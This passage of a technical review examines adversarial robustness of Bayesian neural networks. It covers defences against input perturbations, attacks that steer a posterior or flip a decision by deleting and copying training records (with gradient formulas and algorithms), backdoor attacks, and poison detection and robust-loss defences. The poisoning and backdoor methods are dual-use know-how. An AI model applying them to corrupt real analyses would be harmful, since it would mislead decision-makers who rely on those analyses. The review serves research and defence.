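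The mixture also had an advantage because its training attacks included PGD and PGD+, which the tests also used. The defence with a learned attacker is more informative in this respect, because it trained against perturbations generated by a second neural network and still reached 60% under PGD.

The reactive defence has the highest accuracy under PGD, but Arce and colleagues do not state in the main text whether the attacker accounted for the search through the training data. If the attack targeted only the plain BNN, it would be a transfer attack on the defended system and would overstate its robustness. The reactive defences also give poor probabilities. The offline version had an average negative log-likelihood of about 10 on clean images. Arce and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to oversmoothing, but smooth predictions would score near 2.3, and a value of 10 means that the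 model made some errors with extreme confidence.

In regression, the undefended BNN failed much more dramatically. The table gives the root mean squared error, again for perturbations of length 2.

| Defence | Wine, clean | Wine, PGD | Wine, entropy | Energy, clean | Energy, PGD | Energy, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 15.19 | 15.63 | 2.32 | 8.55 | 8.11 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.76 | 6.46 | 6.70 | 2.41 | 6.26 | 6.26 |
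| Mixture of attacks | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 2.27 | 2.93 | 2.95 |
| Attacks from a learned network | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 2.25 | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Reactive, online | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 2.96 | 3.19 | 3.10 |

The wine scores have a standard deviation of a little under 0.9, so always predicting the average score would give an error of about 0.9 under any attack. None of the defences clearly beats that at this perturbation size, and the reactive defence does worse than that even on clean data. On the energy dataset, which concerns the energy efficiency of buildings, the mixture and the reactive defence keep the error under PGD close to its value on clean data.

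### Noise without a posterior

All the networks in these channel experiments are BNNs, so the results compare ways of training a BNN and cannot show how much the posterior helps. The randomness in the training attacks might help a non-Bayesian network just as much.

Noise can make an ordinary network look much more robust. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, took their idea from the brain, where neurons respond differently to the same stimulus each time. They trained a small convolutional network on FashionMNIST, with a single value for each weight rather than a posterior distribution, and recorded how attacks changed the activity in one of its layers. They then added Gaussian noise with the same covariance as those changes to that layer and retrained the later layers on clean images.

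With correlated noise in the second layer, accuracy under AutoPGD (a version of PGD that sets its own step size) at $\epsilon=0.1$ was 54%. It was 37% when the noise kept each neuron's variance but not the correlations, and 26% when all neurons received independent noise of equal variance. In the first layer, noise that kept only each neuron's variance did best, at 56%, and equal-variance noise reached 50%. The correlations are therefore not always necessary. Adding Gaussian noise to the input images worked about as well against weak and moderate attacks.

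Feng and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 4% to 7% for undefended BNNs under PGD on the same dataset at the same $\epsilon$, though the networks and attacks differ. Random activity creates the same difficulty for an attacker as random weights, so part of the 54% is an artefact of the kind Zimmermann found unless AutoPGD averaged its gradients over the noise at every step. The correlated noise had much less of an advantage against Square Attack.

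Isolating the effect of the posterior would require comparing a BNN with ordinary networks that have the same adversarial training, amount of noise and number of averaged predictions. The re-test of Adv-BNN comes closest to this comparison, with a benefit of 0.6 to 2.6 points. Feng and colleagues note that, among defences against perturbations of the usual size, only those based on adversarial training have held up over time.

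### What robust training costs

Clean accuracy usually falls as robustness rises, and most of the methods have a setting that controls the balance. In the robust likelihood this setting is $\lambda$, and lowering it from 0.75 to 0.25 raised the certified accuracy of Bayes by Backprop on MNIST by about 50 points. The CIFAR-10 networks that were certifiable at an $\epsilon$ of a single grey level were only about 60% accurate on clean images. For the channel defences, the mix of clean and attacked training images matters most. The network trained against a learned attacker had a clean accuracy of 96% when half its training images were attacked, but 59% when all of them were. Preble and colleagues found that stronger noise improved robustness to AutoPGD but lowered clean accuracy.

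The effect on uncertainty is less clear. Wicker and colleagues found that training with interval bounds made MNIST networks less certain about pictures of clothing, as one would want, but made CIFAR-10 networks less certain about all images, including those they were meant to recognise.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Adv-BNN doubles the number of parameters, but it draws weights once per PGD step, so training is about as fast as ordinary adversarial training, and 10 to 20 forward passes are enough for a prediction. IG-BNN stores ten networks, so generating one adversarial image with ten PGD steps takes 100 network gradients, compared with ten for an ordinary network. Interval bounds take less computation than either attack because they need only about two forward passes per image and no PGD steps.

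## Steering the posterior by deleting and copying training data

Robust training protects a BNN against inputs that an attacker changes at prediction time, but it assumes that the training set is sound. An attacker who can edit the training set can change the posterior by deleting some genuine examples and copying others, without inventing any false records.

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, showed how to choose which training examples to delete or copy so that the posterior moves towards a distribution of the attacker's choice. Arce and colleagues similarly steer a prediction by changing one input at prediction time. In the poisoning attack, the attacker knows the data, the prior and the likelihood, and the victim suspects nothing. In principle the method works on any model whose posterior one can sample, but Carreau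 and colleagues have tested it only on regressions and hierarchical models, not on neural networks.

### Counts, a budget and a target

The attacker gives each training example $i$ a whole number $n_i$, its count. A count of 0 deletes the example, 1 keeps it, and 2 adds one copy. (Carreau and colleagues call these numbers weights, but they have nothing to do with the weights of a network.) If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the posterior after the attack is

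$$p_n(\theta)=\frac{1}{Z(n)}\,p(\theta)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)^{n_i}$$

where $Z(n)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The attacker chooses a target distribution $p_A(\theta)$ and looks for the counts that minimise $\mathrm{KL}[p_A\,\|\,p_n]$ subject to

$$\sum_i|n_i-1|\le B,\qquad n_i\le L$$

The budget $B$ limits the total number of deletions and extra copies, and $L$ limits how often any one example may appear.

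Suppose someone has measured an unknown quantity $\theta$ five times, with results 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The noise has variance 1 and the prior is $N(0,1)$. The inverse of the posterior variance is 1 for the prior plus 1 for each measurement, so the variance is 1/6. The posterior mean is the sum of the measurements divided by 6, which is $10/6\approx1.67$. If an attacker deletes the 4 and copies the 0, the data become 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the mean falls to $6/6=1.0$, a shift of 1.6 posterior standard deviations. There are still five measurements, so the variance is still 1/6, and the attack can't be detected from the variance or the size of the dataset.

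### The gradient of the KL divergence

Write $f_i(\theta)=\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)$ for the log-likelihood of example $i$. The part of the KL divergence that depends on the counts is

$$\log Z(n)-\sum_i n_i\,\mathbb{E}_{p_A}[f_i]$$

$Z(n)$ is the integral of the prior times $\exp(\sum_i n_if_i)$, so differentiating it with respect to $n_i$ brings down a factor $f_i$. The derivative of $\log Z(n)$ is therefore the average of $f_i$ under the current posterior, and the gradient is a difference of two expected log-likelihoods:

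$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial n_i}=\mathbb{E}_{p_n}[f_i]-\mathbb{E}_{p_A}[f_i]$$

If the current posterior explains an example better than the target does, the gradient is positive and the attacker should lower that example's count. With $N(1,\tfrac16)$ as the target, the five measurements have these gradients before any change:

| Measurement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
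| Gradient | −0.89 | −0.22 | 0.44 | 1.11 | 1.78 |

Carreau and colleagues measure the divergence from the target to the posterior because the attacker can estimate both averages in its gradient without bias from samples. The gradient of the reverse divergence also contains the target's density, which an attacker who can only sample from the target does not have.

Searching over whole numbers is hard, so the attacker first allows fractional counts. This relaxed problem is convex, because the second derivatives of the divergence form the covariance matrix of the $f_i$ under the current posterior. In any direction $u$, the curvature is the variance of $\sum_iu_if_i$, which cannot be negative. A descent therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. It proceeds as follows:

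1. Draw samples from the current posterior $p_n$ and from the target.
2. Compute the average log-likelihood of each example under both sets of samples and subtract.
3. Move the counts a small step against this gradient.
4. Project the counts back to the nearest point that respects $B$ and $L$.
5. Repeat until the divergence hardly falls any more, then round the counts to whole numbers.

Rounding turns fractional changes of more than one half into full changes, largest first, until the budget runs out. With $B=2$ and changes of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, it makes the first two full changes and drops the third. But if the relaxed solution spreads the same budget over five changes of 0.4, rounding drops all of them and leaves the training data unchanged.

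Carreau and colleagues prove that the descent approaches the relaxed optimum at a rate of $1/t$ after $t$ steps if the curvature is positive in every direction. That condition fails in the example because each $f_i$ is a combination of $\theta$, $\theta^2$ and a constant, so the covariance matrix of the five log-likelihoods gives positive curvature in at most two directions. It also fails in ordinary regressions with many examples. The objective is still convex, so descent can reach an optimum, but the proven rate does not apply.

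An alternative avoids rounding by changing one count at a time by a full unit. The simplest version picks the count with the largest gradient, but this can raise the divergence. In the example, the first step deletes the 4 and lowers the divergence from 1.33 to 0.11. The 3 now has the largest gradient, but deleting it would raise the divergence to 0.16. A second-order version, which also accounts for curvature, deletes the 2 instead and lowers the divergence to 0.04. Copying the 0 would have matched the target exactly, but the second-order estimate is approximate and ranks that change slightly below deleting the 2.

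### Results on regressions

The table gives the main results of Carreau and colleagues. The first three models are linear regressions and the last is a logistic regression.

| Data | Quantity attacked | Changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 simulated points | slope | 30 | about 0.3 | about 0 |
| 404 Boston house prices | effect of the number of rooms | 30 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 16,560 Mexican businesses | effect of microcredit on profit | 20 | −4.7 | 6.3 |
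| 979 text messages | probability that the word "your" counts against spam | 25 | 0.6% | over 90% |

In the simulated regression, the target was the original posterior with the slope's mean set to zero. Second-order methods came closest to this target. Beyond 40 changes, the rounded solutions got worse as the budget grew, because fewer of the relaxed counts were close to whole numbers.

Noisy data made the attack easier because the most useful points to delete or copy are those far from the regression line, and noise-free data have no such points. With only ten changes, the slope hardly moved when the noise was very small, but it fell to about 0.05 when the noise had a standard deviation of 1.

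On the house-price data, the attack left the coefficient for a house's age and most of the others nearly unchanged. An attacker who assumed the wrong prior for the victim did about as well as one who knew the right one. Across three priors for the attacker and three for the victim, the mean effect of the number of rooms fell to between 0.5 and 0.9. When the victim used a much narrower prior, with variance 0.01, the mean effect stayed at 1.4 to 1.6. Carreau and colleagues take this as evidence that informative priors are more robust, but they centred this prior on 3.0, close to the right answer, so the result shows only that accurate prior knowledge helps.

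The microcredit data come from a randomised trial. On the clean data, the 95% interval for the effect included zero, so there was no reliable sign that microcredit raised profits. After the attack, the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker might then expand the programme because of changes to 0.12% of the data. The attack shifted the mean to 6.3 and cut the standard deviation from 6.0 to 3.2. With the original standard deviation, the interval would have run from about −5.5 to 18, which still includes zero.

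The attacker can also target uncertainty alone. In the simulated regression, 25 changes doubled the slope's posterior standard deviation of 0.048, and 40 nearly tripled it. Lowering it was harder, and an attacker aiming for a tenth of the original value reduced it by only about 25% while also moving the mean. The precision of the slope depends on the sum of the squared feature values. If each point may appear at most twice, that sum can at most double, so the standard deviation can fall by no more than about 29% unless the estimated noise falls too. Raising the standard deviation by deletion has no such limit, because removing enough of the extreme points destroys most of the information about the slope.

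### Steering only the chosen moments

Two papers from 2026 extend the attack. In one, Caballero, Naveiro and Lunday let the attacker change the data values themselves. In the example, changing the 4 to a 0 has the same effect as the earlier deletion and copy. Lowering all five measurements by 0.8 also has this effect and may be harder to notice. Their analysis covers models with exponential-family likelihoods and conjugate priors, whose posteriors have exact formulas, but it does not cover BNNs.

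The other paper keeps to deletions and copies but changes what the attacker must specify. The KL attack needs a full target distribution over all parameters, although most attackers care about one or two quantities. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, replace the KL divergence with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares the averages of functions under two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and reports the largest difference for any function in a given class. A kernel $k(\theta,\theta')$, which measures the similarity of two parameter settings, defines the class, and the squared discrepancy is

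$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k(\theta,\theta')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k(\theta,\theta')]+\mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k(\theta,\theta')]$$

where the subscripts show which distributions $\theta$ and $\theta'$ come from. With a Gaussian kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the attacker still has to specify everything. But suppose the attacker cares only about the posterior averages of a few functions $h_j$, such as one regression coefficient. With the kernel $k(\theta,\theta')=\sum_jh_j(\theta)h_j(\theta')$, the formula reduces to

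$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\sum_j\big(\mathbb{E}_{p_n}[h_j]-\mathbb{E}_{p_A}[h_j]\big)^2$$

The attacker now needs only one target number for each $h_j$. If $\Delta_j$ is the current distance from that number, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\partial n_i}=2\sum_j\Delta_j\,\mathrm{Cov}_{p_n}(h_j,f_i)$$

The covariance is positive if parameter settings with a high $h_j$ also fit example $i$ well. Such an example raises the average of $h_j$, so the attacker deletes it to lower the average.

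With this flexibility, the attacker's problem is no longer convex. The attacker is guaranteed to reach only a point where the gradient is small, and with a fixed number of samples per step, sampling noise limits how small it gets.

Naveiro and colleagues compared the two kernels on a linear regression with 200 simulated points and two features with a correlation of 0.8. The attacker wanted to move the first coefficient from about 2 to 0. With 100 changes, the moment kernel reached 0, but the second coefficient rose from −0.8 to about 0.7. The Gaussian kernel moved the first coefficient only to about 0.5 but kept the second near −0.6. When two features are correlated, one coefficient can partly compensate for the other, so it is harder to change one alone. At a correlation of 0.2, the two kernels gave the same result.

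To widen the posterior of a coefficient $\beta$ without moving its mean, an attack can aim to raise the average of $(\beta-\bar\beta)^2$, where $\bar\beta$ is the original mean. Raising the average of $\beta^2$ works less well because it also grows when the mean moves away from zero, and moving the mean is much easier than raising the variance. In the simulation, the attack using $\beta^2$ shifted the mean in its first step and then stalled. Using $(\beta-\bar\beta)^2$ removes this shortcut, and 100 changes then raised the variance from 0.014 to between 0.22 and 0.28 and moved the mean by at most about 0.15.

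A more realistic test used 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. The model was a spatial regression for zinc concentration, with a Gaussian process for the differences between locations. On the clean data, frequent flooding was associated with more zinc (coefficient 0.42, 95% interval 0.18 to 0.66). The attacker could only delete samples, and deleting 20 lowered the coefficient to 0.05 (95% interval −0.21 to 0.30). A simpler attack, which deleted the 20 samples that most strongly supported a flooding effect, worked markedly less well because it did not account for the other features or the spatial pattern.

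### Flipping a decision

A Bayesian decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over the posterior. To induce action $A$, the attacker looks at the utility gap between each alternative $k$ and $A$:

$$g_k(\theta)=u(k,\theta)-u(A,\theta)$$

Action $A$ is chosen exactly when the posterior average of every gap is below zero. These averages are moments, so the attacker can use the gaps as the functions $h_j$ and set every target to $-\gamma$, where $\gamma > 0$ is a small safety margin. If the squared MMD falls below $\gamma^2$, every average is within $\gamma$ of its target and therefore negative, so the decision has flipped to $A$.

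With three or more actions, this objective can lead the attacker to waste part of the budget. If $\gamma=50$ and one alternative already has a gap of −500, that gap is 450 away from its target. The attacker then uses some of the allowed changes to make this alternative more attractive, although it is already far from being chosen. Penalising only the gaps above $-\gamma$ would avoid this.

Naveiro and colleagues tested the attack on a regulator's decision about radon in a new home in Lake County, Minnesota. The regulator either orders remediation, at a cost of 2,000, or accepts the expected health cost of the radon. The model was a hierarchical regression that pools information across counties, fitted to radon measurements from 919 homes in 85 Minnesota counties. On the clean data, the expected health cost was 2,188, so the regulator would order remediation. The attacker, for example a developer,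 could delete only measurements from homes in other counties.

Deleting seven homes, 0.76% of the data, lowered the expected health cost to 1,976 and the gap from 188 to −24, so doing nothing became the better choice. The deletions affected Lake County through the parameters that all counties share. They lowered its predicted radon level and the predicted spread. The spread matters because a few very high readings account for much of the expected cost. Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because its decision was fairly close, so seven deletions would not flip every county's decision.

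### Stale rankings and influence diagnostics

The attack that needs the least computation computes the gradient once, on the clean data, and makes the $B$ changes with the largest gradients all at once. Both papers call it FGSM, after the one-step attack on images. Its ranking of the changes is out of date as soon as the posterior changes.

Suppose the attacker in the example wants a posterior mean of 0 and may make four changes. For this goal, the gradient is proportional to a measurement's distance from the current mean. An attacker who ranks the changes once, on the clean data with a mean of 1.67, deletes the 4, copies the 0, deletes the 3 and copies the 1. The first three changes lower the mean to 0.6, so copying the 1 raises it to 0.67. An attacker who recomputes the ranking after every change deletes the 4, the 3, the 2 and the 1, which leaves only the 0 and a mean of exactly 0.

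Naveiro and colleagues saw this stalling in their simulated regression. On the Meuse data, the one-shot attack did not reach the target with any budget up to 40 deletions. Recomputing the ranking after each deletion reached it with 30, and descent with rounding came close with 20.

A stale ranking can also make an attack overshoot, as when the one-shot attack pushed the simulated slope past zero in the KL experiments. But it was the only method that made the word "your" count against spam with a probability above 90%, because it disturbed the other coefficients more than the KL objective allows. An attacker who doesn't care about side effects may therefore do well with the one-shot attack.

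Statisticians developed nearly the same ranking for a different purpose. In 2020, Broderick, Giordano and Meager proposed a robustness check that looks for the smallest share of the data whose removal would reverse a conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues extended the check in 2024 to posteriors sampled by Markov chain Monte Carlo. These diagnostics give each example an influence score, which approximates how much removing that example would change a result. For a posterior average of $h$, the score is the covariance between $h$ and $f_i$. According to Naveiro and colleagues, their one-shot attack is essentially this diagnostic if the attacker only deletes examples and targets a single moment.

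The diagnostic therefore has the same weakness, and a defender who relies on the scores alone could overestimate robustness. In the example, the scores are 0.39 for the 4 and 0.22 for the 3, so the predicted mean without them is 1.06, but the actual mean is 0.75. A defender using only the scores would wrongly conclude that two deletions could not push the mean below 1. Refitting the model would correct this error.

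Checking a single conclusion also differs from attacking the whole posterior. In the microcredit trial, one business in the treated group is an extreme outlier, and removing it alone shifts the estimated effect strongly upwards. When Carreau and colleagues set a moderate target and allowed one deletion, their KL attack did not delete this business, because doing so would also have changed the estimated noise too much. It deleted a different business, which moved the effect only from −4.7 to −3.7.

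### What changes for a BNN

Carreau and colleagues say that deep Bayesian models could be attacked in the same way, but that their parameters are less compelling targets because they are hard to interpret. A more basic problem is that swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer with 50 neurons has $50!$ equivalent arrangements, or about $3\times10^{64}$. If the prior treats all neurons alike, the exact posterior gives every arrangement the same density, whichever examples the attacker deletes or copies. It therefore makes no sense to steer the posterior mean of one neuron's weight, because the corresponding weights of all the other neurons in the layer have the same mean.

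The KL divergence is also hard to interpret in this situation. If the target covers only one arrangement, even a perfect attack leaves a divergence of at least $\ln(50!)\approx148$. The gradient is still unaffected, because the log-likelihoods are the same in every arrangement.

With the moment kernel, the attacker can avoid this problem by choosing a function of the network's output, though neither paper tries this. Let $h$ be the probability that a network gives to the correct class of one test image. The posterior average of $h$ is the BNN's predicted probability for that class, and rearranging neurons does not change it. The utility gaps then become differences between averaged class probabilities, so flipping the decision means making the BNN misclassify the image. The attacker would delete the training examples that posterior samples tend to fit well when they also classify the test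 image correctly.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation that sampling requires. Every step of the descent changes the posterior and requires new samples from it. In the simulated regression, Naveiro and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per gradient estimate and allowed up to 500 steps, or up to a million samples in total. That was easy because the posterior had an exact formula. The house-price posterior required Markov chain Monte Carlo, and an attack with 60 changes took Carreau and colleagues up to 156 seconds, even though the data had only 13 features. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Izmailov and colleagues, a single HMC sample took more than 70,000 gradient steps over the whole training set. Starting each chain where the previous one ended shortens the sampling, but not nearly enough to make the attack practical for such a network.

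A one-shot attack is computationally feasible because it needs samples only from the clean posterior. With 1,000 samples and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, it takes 60 million forward passes. Fewer samples make the ranking unreliable. With 100 samples, a correlation estimate has a random error of about 0.1, so some of the 60,000 images would show correlations of about 0.4 by chance. Even with enough samples, the ranking would become outdated as the attack changes the posterior.

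The gradient formulas also rely on the exact posterior, in which a count multiplies an example's log-likelihood. Most BNNs use an approximate posterior, for which the formulas no longer hold exactly. For example, if two parameters have a Gaussian posterior with a correlation of −0.8, mean-field variational inference finds the right means but ignores the correlation and gives each parameter only 36% of its true variance. Covariances computed from its samples would therefore misjudge how far a deletion moves the mean. The attacker would have to retrain the BNN to find out what a deletion does.

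Finally, most training images may be of little use to an attacker. If every posterior sample gives an image's label a probability above 0.999, the image's log-likelihood is between about −0.001 and 0 for every sample, and deleting the image hardly changes the samples' relative probabilities. This matches the finding that clean regression data are hard to attack. On a dataset like MNIST, an attacker limited to deletions and copies would probably have to rely on the few ambiguous or mislabelled digits.

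## Backdoors and defences against corrupted training data

An attacker who can add altered images to the training set can plant a backdoor, which is more direct than deleting or copying genuine images. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model assign the attacker's chosen label to any input with a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The model predicts normally on all other inputs, so clean accuracy hardly changes and an ordinary test does not reveal the backdoor. The same trigger works on any image, whereas PGD has to compute a new perturbation for each one.

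### The claim that BNNs are immune

Pan and Mishra (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Bayesian Neural Networks using Reverse Distribution*, call BNNs "inherently immune" to backdoors. They argue that the random weights disrupt both how the network recognises the trigger and how it responds. To support this, they ran two standard attacks, one that poisons the training data and another, BadNets, that merges a trigger detector into the finished network. Both attacks had a 100% success rate against ordinary networks.

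On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, poisoning had a success rate of 42% against BNNs trained with Bayes by Backprop, and BadNets had a success rate of 60%. Neither exceeded 25% on CIFAR-100, which has photographs in 100 classes. Pan and Mishra's own attack, which changes the weight distributions directly, reached 100%.

Tests of two attacks on three datasets, with one inference method, are little evidence that BNNs are immune to backdoors. On Iris, random guessing would produce the attacker's label a third of the time, so an attack success rate of 42% is close to failure. But on CIFAR-100 the chance rate is 1%, and a backdoor that works on up to a quarter of inputs is a serious problem. Pan and Mishra describe merging a detector into a BNN as infeasible, yet BadNets did better than poisoning on Iris, and they do not explain how they merged the detector. They also report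 a clean accuracy of 99.5% without naming the dataset, and an eight-layer network like theirs could not come close to that on CIFAR-100.

Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect backdoors to work, because poisoned examples enter the likelihood in the same way as genuine ones. Suppose one network has learned the trigger and gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.99 on poisoned images, while another ignores the trigger and gives that label 0.01. If they do equally well on clean images, 100 poisoned examples favour the backdoored network by a factor of $99^{100}$, or about $10^{200}$. Unless the prior strongly favours networks without the backdoor, nearly every posterior sample will have it, so averaging over the samples cannot remove it.

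Immunity is even less plausible if the attacker trains the model for the victim, the case Pan and Mishra consider. Such an attacker can shrink the spread of every weight to almost zero, which turns the BNN into an ordinary backdoored network.

### Looking for poison in the uncertainty

In an earlier experiment, *Deep Probabilistic Models to Detect Data Poisoning Attacks* (Subedar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2019) had already produced BNNs with working backdoors. The study trained mean-field variational BNNs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a small pixel pattern as the trigger. Poisoned images made up between 10% and 50% of the training set, and each was labelled as the class after its true one. The backdoor worked on 99.4% to 99.6% of triggered MNIST images and 88% to 90% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 rate is about as high as it could be, because the BNN has to recognise the true class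 before it can output the next one, and its accuracy on clean images was also about 90%.

These BNNs may have been unusually easy to backdoor, because Subedar and colleagues set the prior and the starting point of inference using an ordinary network that had been trained on the same poisoned data and so already contained the backdoor. Nobody seems to have since published a test using HMC or a prior that does not depend on the data, which would settle the question.

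Subedar and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could be used to detect triggered images. They computed the mutual information between label and weights from 40 posterior samples, expecting it to be higher for triggered images. They compared this with an ordinary network and with a density method, which measures how typical an image's internal features are of clean images. The table gives the probability that each detector ranks a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, which would be 50% for guessing.

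| Dataset and detector | 10% poisoned | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, BNN | 83.2% | 69.9% | 61.9% | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| MNIST, ordinary network | 83.6% | 83.3% | 73.4% | 57.7% | 51.7% |
| MNIST, feature density | 99.7% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, BNN | 58.6% | 55.2% | 53.0% | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 54.0% | 71.2% | 51.1% | 51.0% | 55.1% |
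| CIFAR-10, feature density | 95.8% | 85.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 92.0% |

The BNN was no better than the ordinary network on MNIST and close to guessing on CIFAR-10. Epistemic uncertainty is high where training data are lacking, but a poisoning attacker supplies data for the inputs that matter. The more poisoned images there are, the more the posterior samples agree on them. The density method had an important advantage because it used half of a clean validation set to learn what normal features look like.

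Subedar and colleagues describe the BNN more favourably because they rely on a different score, the area under the precision–recall curve. On CIFAR-10, the BNN scored 92%, 82%, 71%, 59% and 49% as the share of poisoned images rose. Random guessing would score 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% if clean images counted as the positive class and the test set had the same mix of clean and poisoned images as the training set. They do not state the test set's mix, but the similarity suggests that these scores also reflect guessing.

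Later work suggests that poison can even lower uncertainty. In *PSBD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and measured dropout uncertainty in an 18-layer network. Images with a BadNets trigger were less uncertain than clean ones throughout training, presumably because a fixed pattern is easier to learn than a natural object. Images poisoned with WaNet, which subtly warps the whole image, were sometimes as uncertain as clean ones or more so. A defender who doesn't know the attack therefore cannot tell whether to look for high or low uncertainty.

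Li and colleagues had more success with a different signal, the drop in a network's confidence when dropout is switched on. The network loses much of its confidence on clean images and often assigns them to another class, but it keeps the same label for triggered images. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this method detected 99.4% of poisoned images on average and flagged 13.6% of clean ones. In a training set with 45,000 clean and 5,000 poisoned images, these rates would mean discarding about 6,100 clean images. The method detected 95.5% of poisoned images on traffic signs and 92.9% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. It needs some clean images to set its threshold. It is also not Bayesian, because the network trains without dropout, so the random passes do not approximate a posterior.

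### How one wrong label can outweigh many right ones

A defender can change the inference so that corrupted examples count for less, without having to find them. The log-likelihood does not limit the effect of a single example. Suppose network A gives the correct class a probability of almost 1 on every image, and network B always gives each of the two classes 0.5. Each correctly labelled image favours A by a factor of 2. If A gives the label of one mislabelled image a probability of $10^{-6}$, that image favours B by a factor of 500,000, and 19 correctly labelled images are needed to offset it. If A is more confident and gives the wrong label a probability of $10^{-60}$, 199 correctly labelled images are needed.

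Futami, Sato and Sugiyama (2017), in *Variational Inference based on Robust Divergences*, limit this effect by replacing the negative log-likelihood with a loss from the $\beta$-divergence, another measure of the gap between two distributions:

$$\ell_\beta(y,x,w)=-\frac{\beta+1}{\beta}\,p(y\mid x,w)^{\beta}+\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x,w)^{1+\beta}$$

The sum runs over all classes and becomes an integral in regression. Apart from a constant, the loss approaches the ordinary one as $\beta$ goes to zero. For any positive $\beta$, it stays finite even if the label has probability zero. With $\beta=0.4$, the mislabelled image favours B by a factor of about 18, whether A assigns its label a probability of $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-60}$. A correct image favours A by a factor of 1.8, so five correct images outweigh the mislabelled one in both cases. The $\gamma$-divergence has a similar effect, but it divides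 the first term by a power of the sum instead of adding the sum.

In regression, the $\beta$-loss reduces the pull of observations far from the prediction. With a noise variance of 1, an observation at distance $r$ from the prediction pulls on it with strength $r$ under the log-likelihood and roughly $r\,e^{-\beta r^2/2}$ under the $\beta$-loss. For $\beta=0.1$, the strength under the $\beta$-loss is 0.95 at a distance of 1, peaks at 1.9 at a distance of about 3.2, and falls to 0.07 at a distance of 10.

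In the earlier example, the measurements are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the posterior mean is 1.67. If an attacker changes the 4 to 100, the posterior mean rises to 17.7. With $\beta=0.1$, the same change moves the peak of the posterior only from 1.57 to 1.15, about where it would be without the fifth measurement.

Futami and colleagues used influence functions to analyse neural networks. If $m$ stands for the parameters of the approximate posterior, $G$ for the data distribution and $\delta_z$ for a distribution concentrated on one example $z$, the influence of $z$ is

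$$\mathrm{IF}(z)=\lim_{t\to0}\frac{m\big((1-t)\,G+t\,\delta_z\big)-m(G)}{t}$$

The influence of a data point $z$ is how fast the posterior moves as a small share $t$ of the data becomes $z$. Under ordinary variational inference, an extreme input has unbounded influence with ReLU units, whose output can grow with their input, but bounded influence with tanh units, whose output stays between −1 and 1. In regression, an extreme output value in the data has unbounded influence with either type of unit. The $\beta$- and $\gamma$-losses bound the influence in all these cases.

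For classification, the proof covers extreme inputs but not wrong labels, so Futami and colleagues estimated the effect of wrong labels numerically. On a dataset of brain recordings, they calculated how much flipping a single training label would change the average test log-likelihood. With $\beta=0.1$, the change was 50 times smaller than with ordinary inference in networks with ReLU units, and about seven times smaller in networks with tanh units.

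### Results with noisy data

They also trained small networks, most with two hidden layers of 20 units, on data with artificial outliers in both inputs and outputs. The table compares ordinary variational inference with the two robust losses and with a simpler remedy. In regression, the remedy is a Student-t distribution for the noise, which gives extreme values more probability than a Gaussian does. In classification, it is a likelihood that allows for wrong labels by keeping every label's probability at or above a chosen minimum.

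| Dataset | Outliers | Ordinary | Simple remedy | $\beta$-loss | $\gamma$-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength (error) | 0% | 8.87 | 7.34 | 7.58 | 7.34 |
| Concrete strength (error) | 20% | 16.8 | 11.1 | 8.15 | 9.25 |
| Power plant output (error) | 0% | 4.41 | 4.43 | 4.37 | 4.45 |
| Power plant output (error) | 20% | 9.97 | 4.56 | 4.41 | 4.53 |
| Spam (accuracy) | 0% | 90.9% | 91.2% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
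| Spam (accuracy) | 20% | 60.6% | 89.8% | 92.2% | 91.6% |
| Brain recordings (accuracy) | 0% | 72.8% | 77.7% | 75.9% | 80.2% |
| Brain recordings (accuracy) | 20% | 56.0% | 60.0% | 56.0% | 72.2% |
| Forest cover (accuracy) | 0% | 65.2% | 73.1% | 70.5% | 73.4% |
| Forest cover (accuracy) | 20% | 56.4% | 71.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% |

The $\gamma$-loss was robust on every dataset, while the $\beta$-loss gave no benefit on the brain recordings with 20% outliers. The simple remedies did nearly as well in several cases, and they have the advantage of being genuine likelihoods, so they still give a Bayesian posterior for a stated model. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Futami and colleagues chose $\beta$ and $\gamma$ by cross-validation for each dataset.

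All these outliers were artificial noise that nobody had optimised against the defence. An attacker who knows that $\beta=0.1$ could add many false values about three standard deviations from the prediction, where each has the most influence. Backdoors are even harder to defend against. A robust loss gives little weight to examples whose labels the network assigns low probability, but early in training the network assigns all labels about the same probability, so poisoned images count as much as clean ones. Once the network has learned the trigger, it assigns the attacker's labels high probability, and the poisoned images keep their full weight. The experiments did not include a backdoor.

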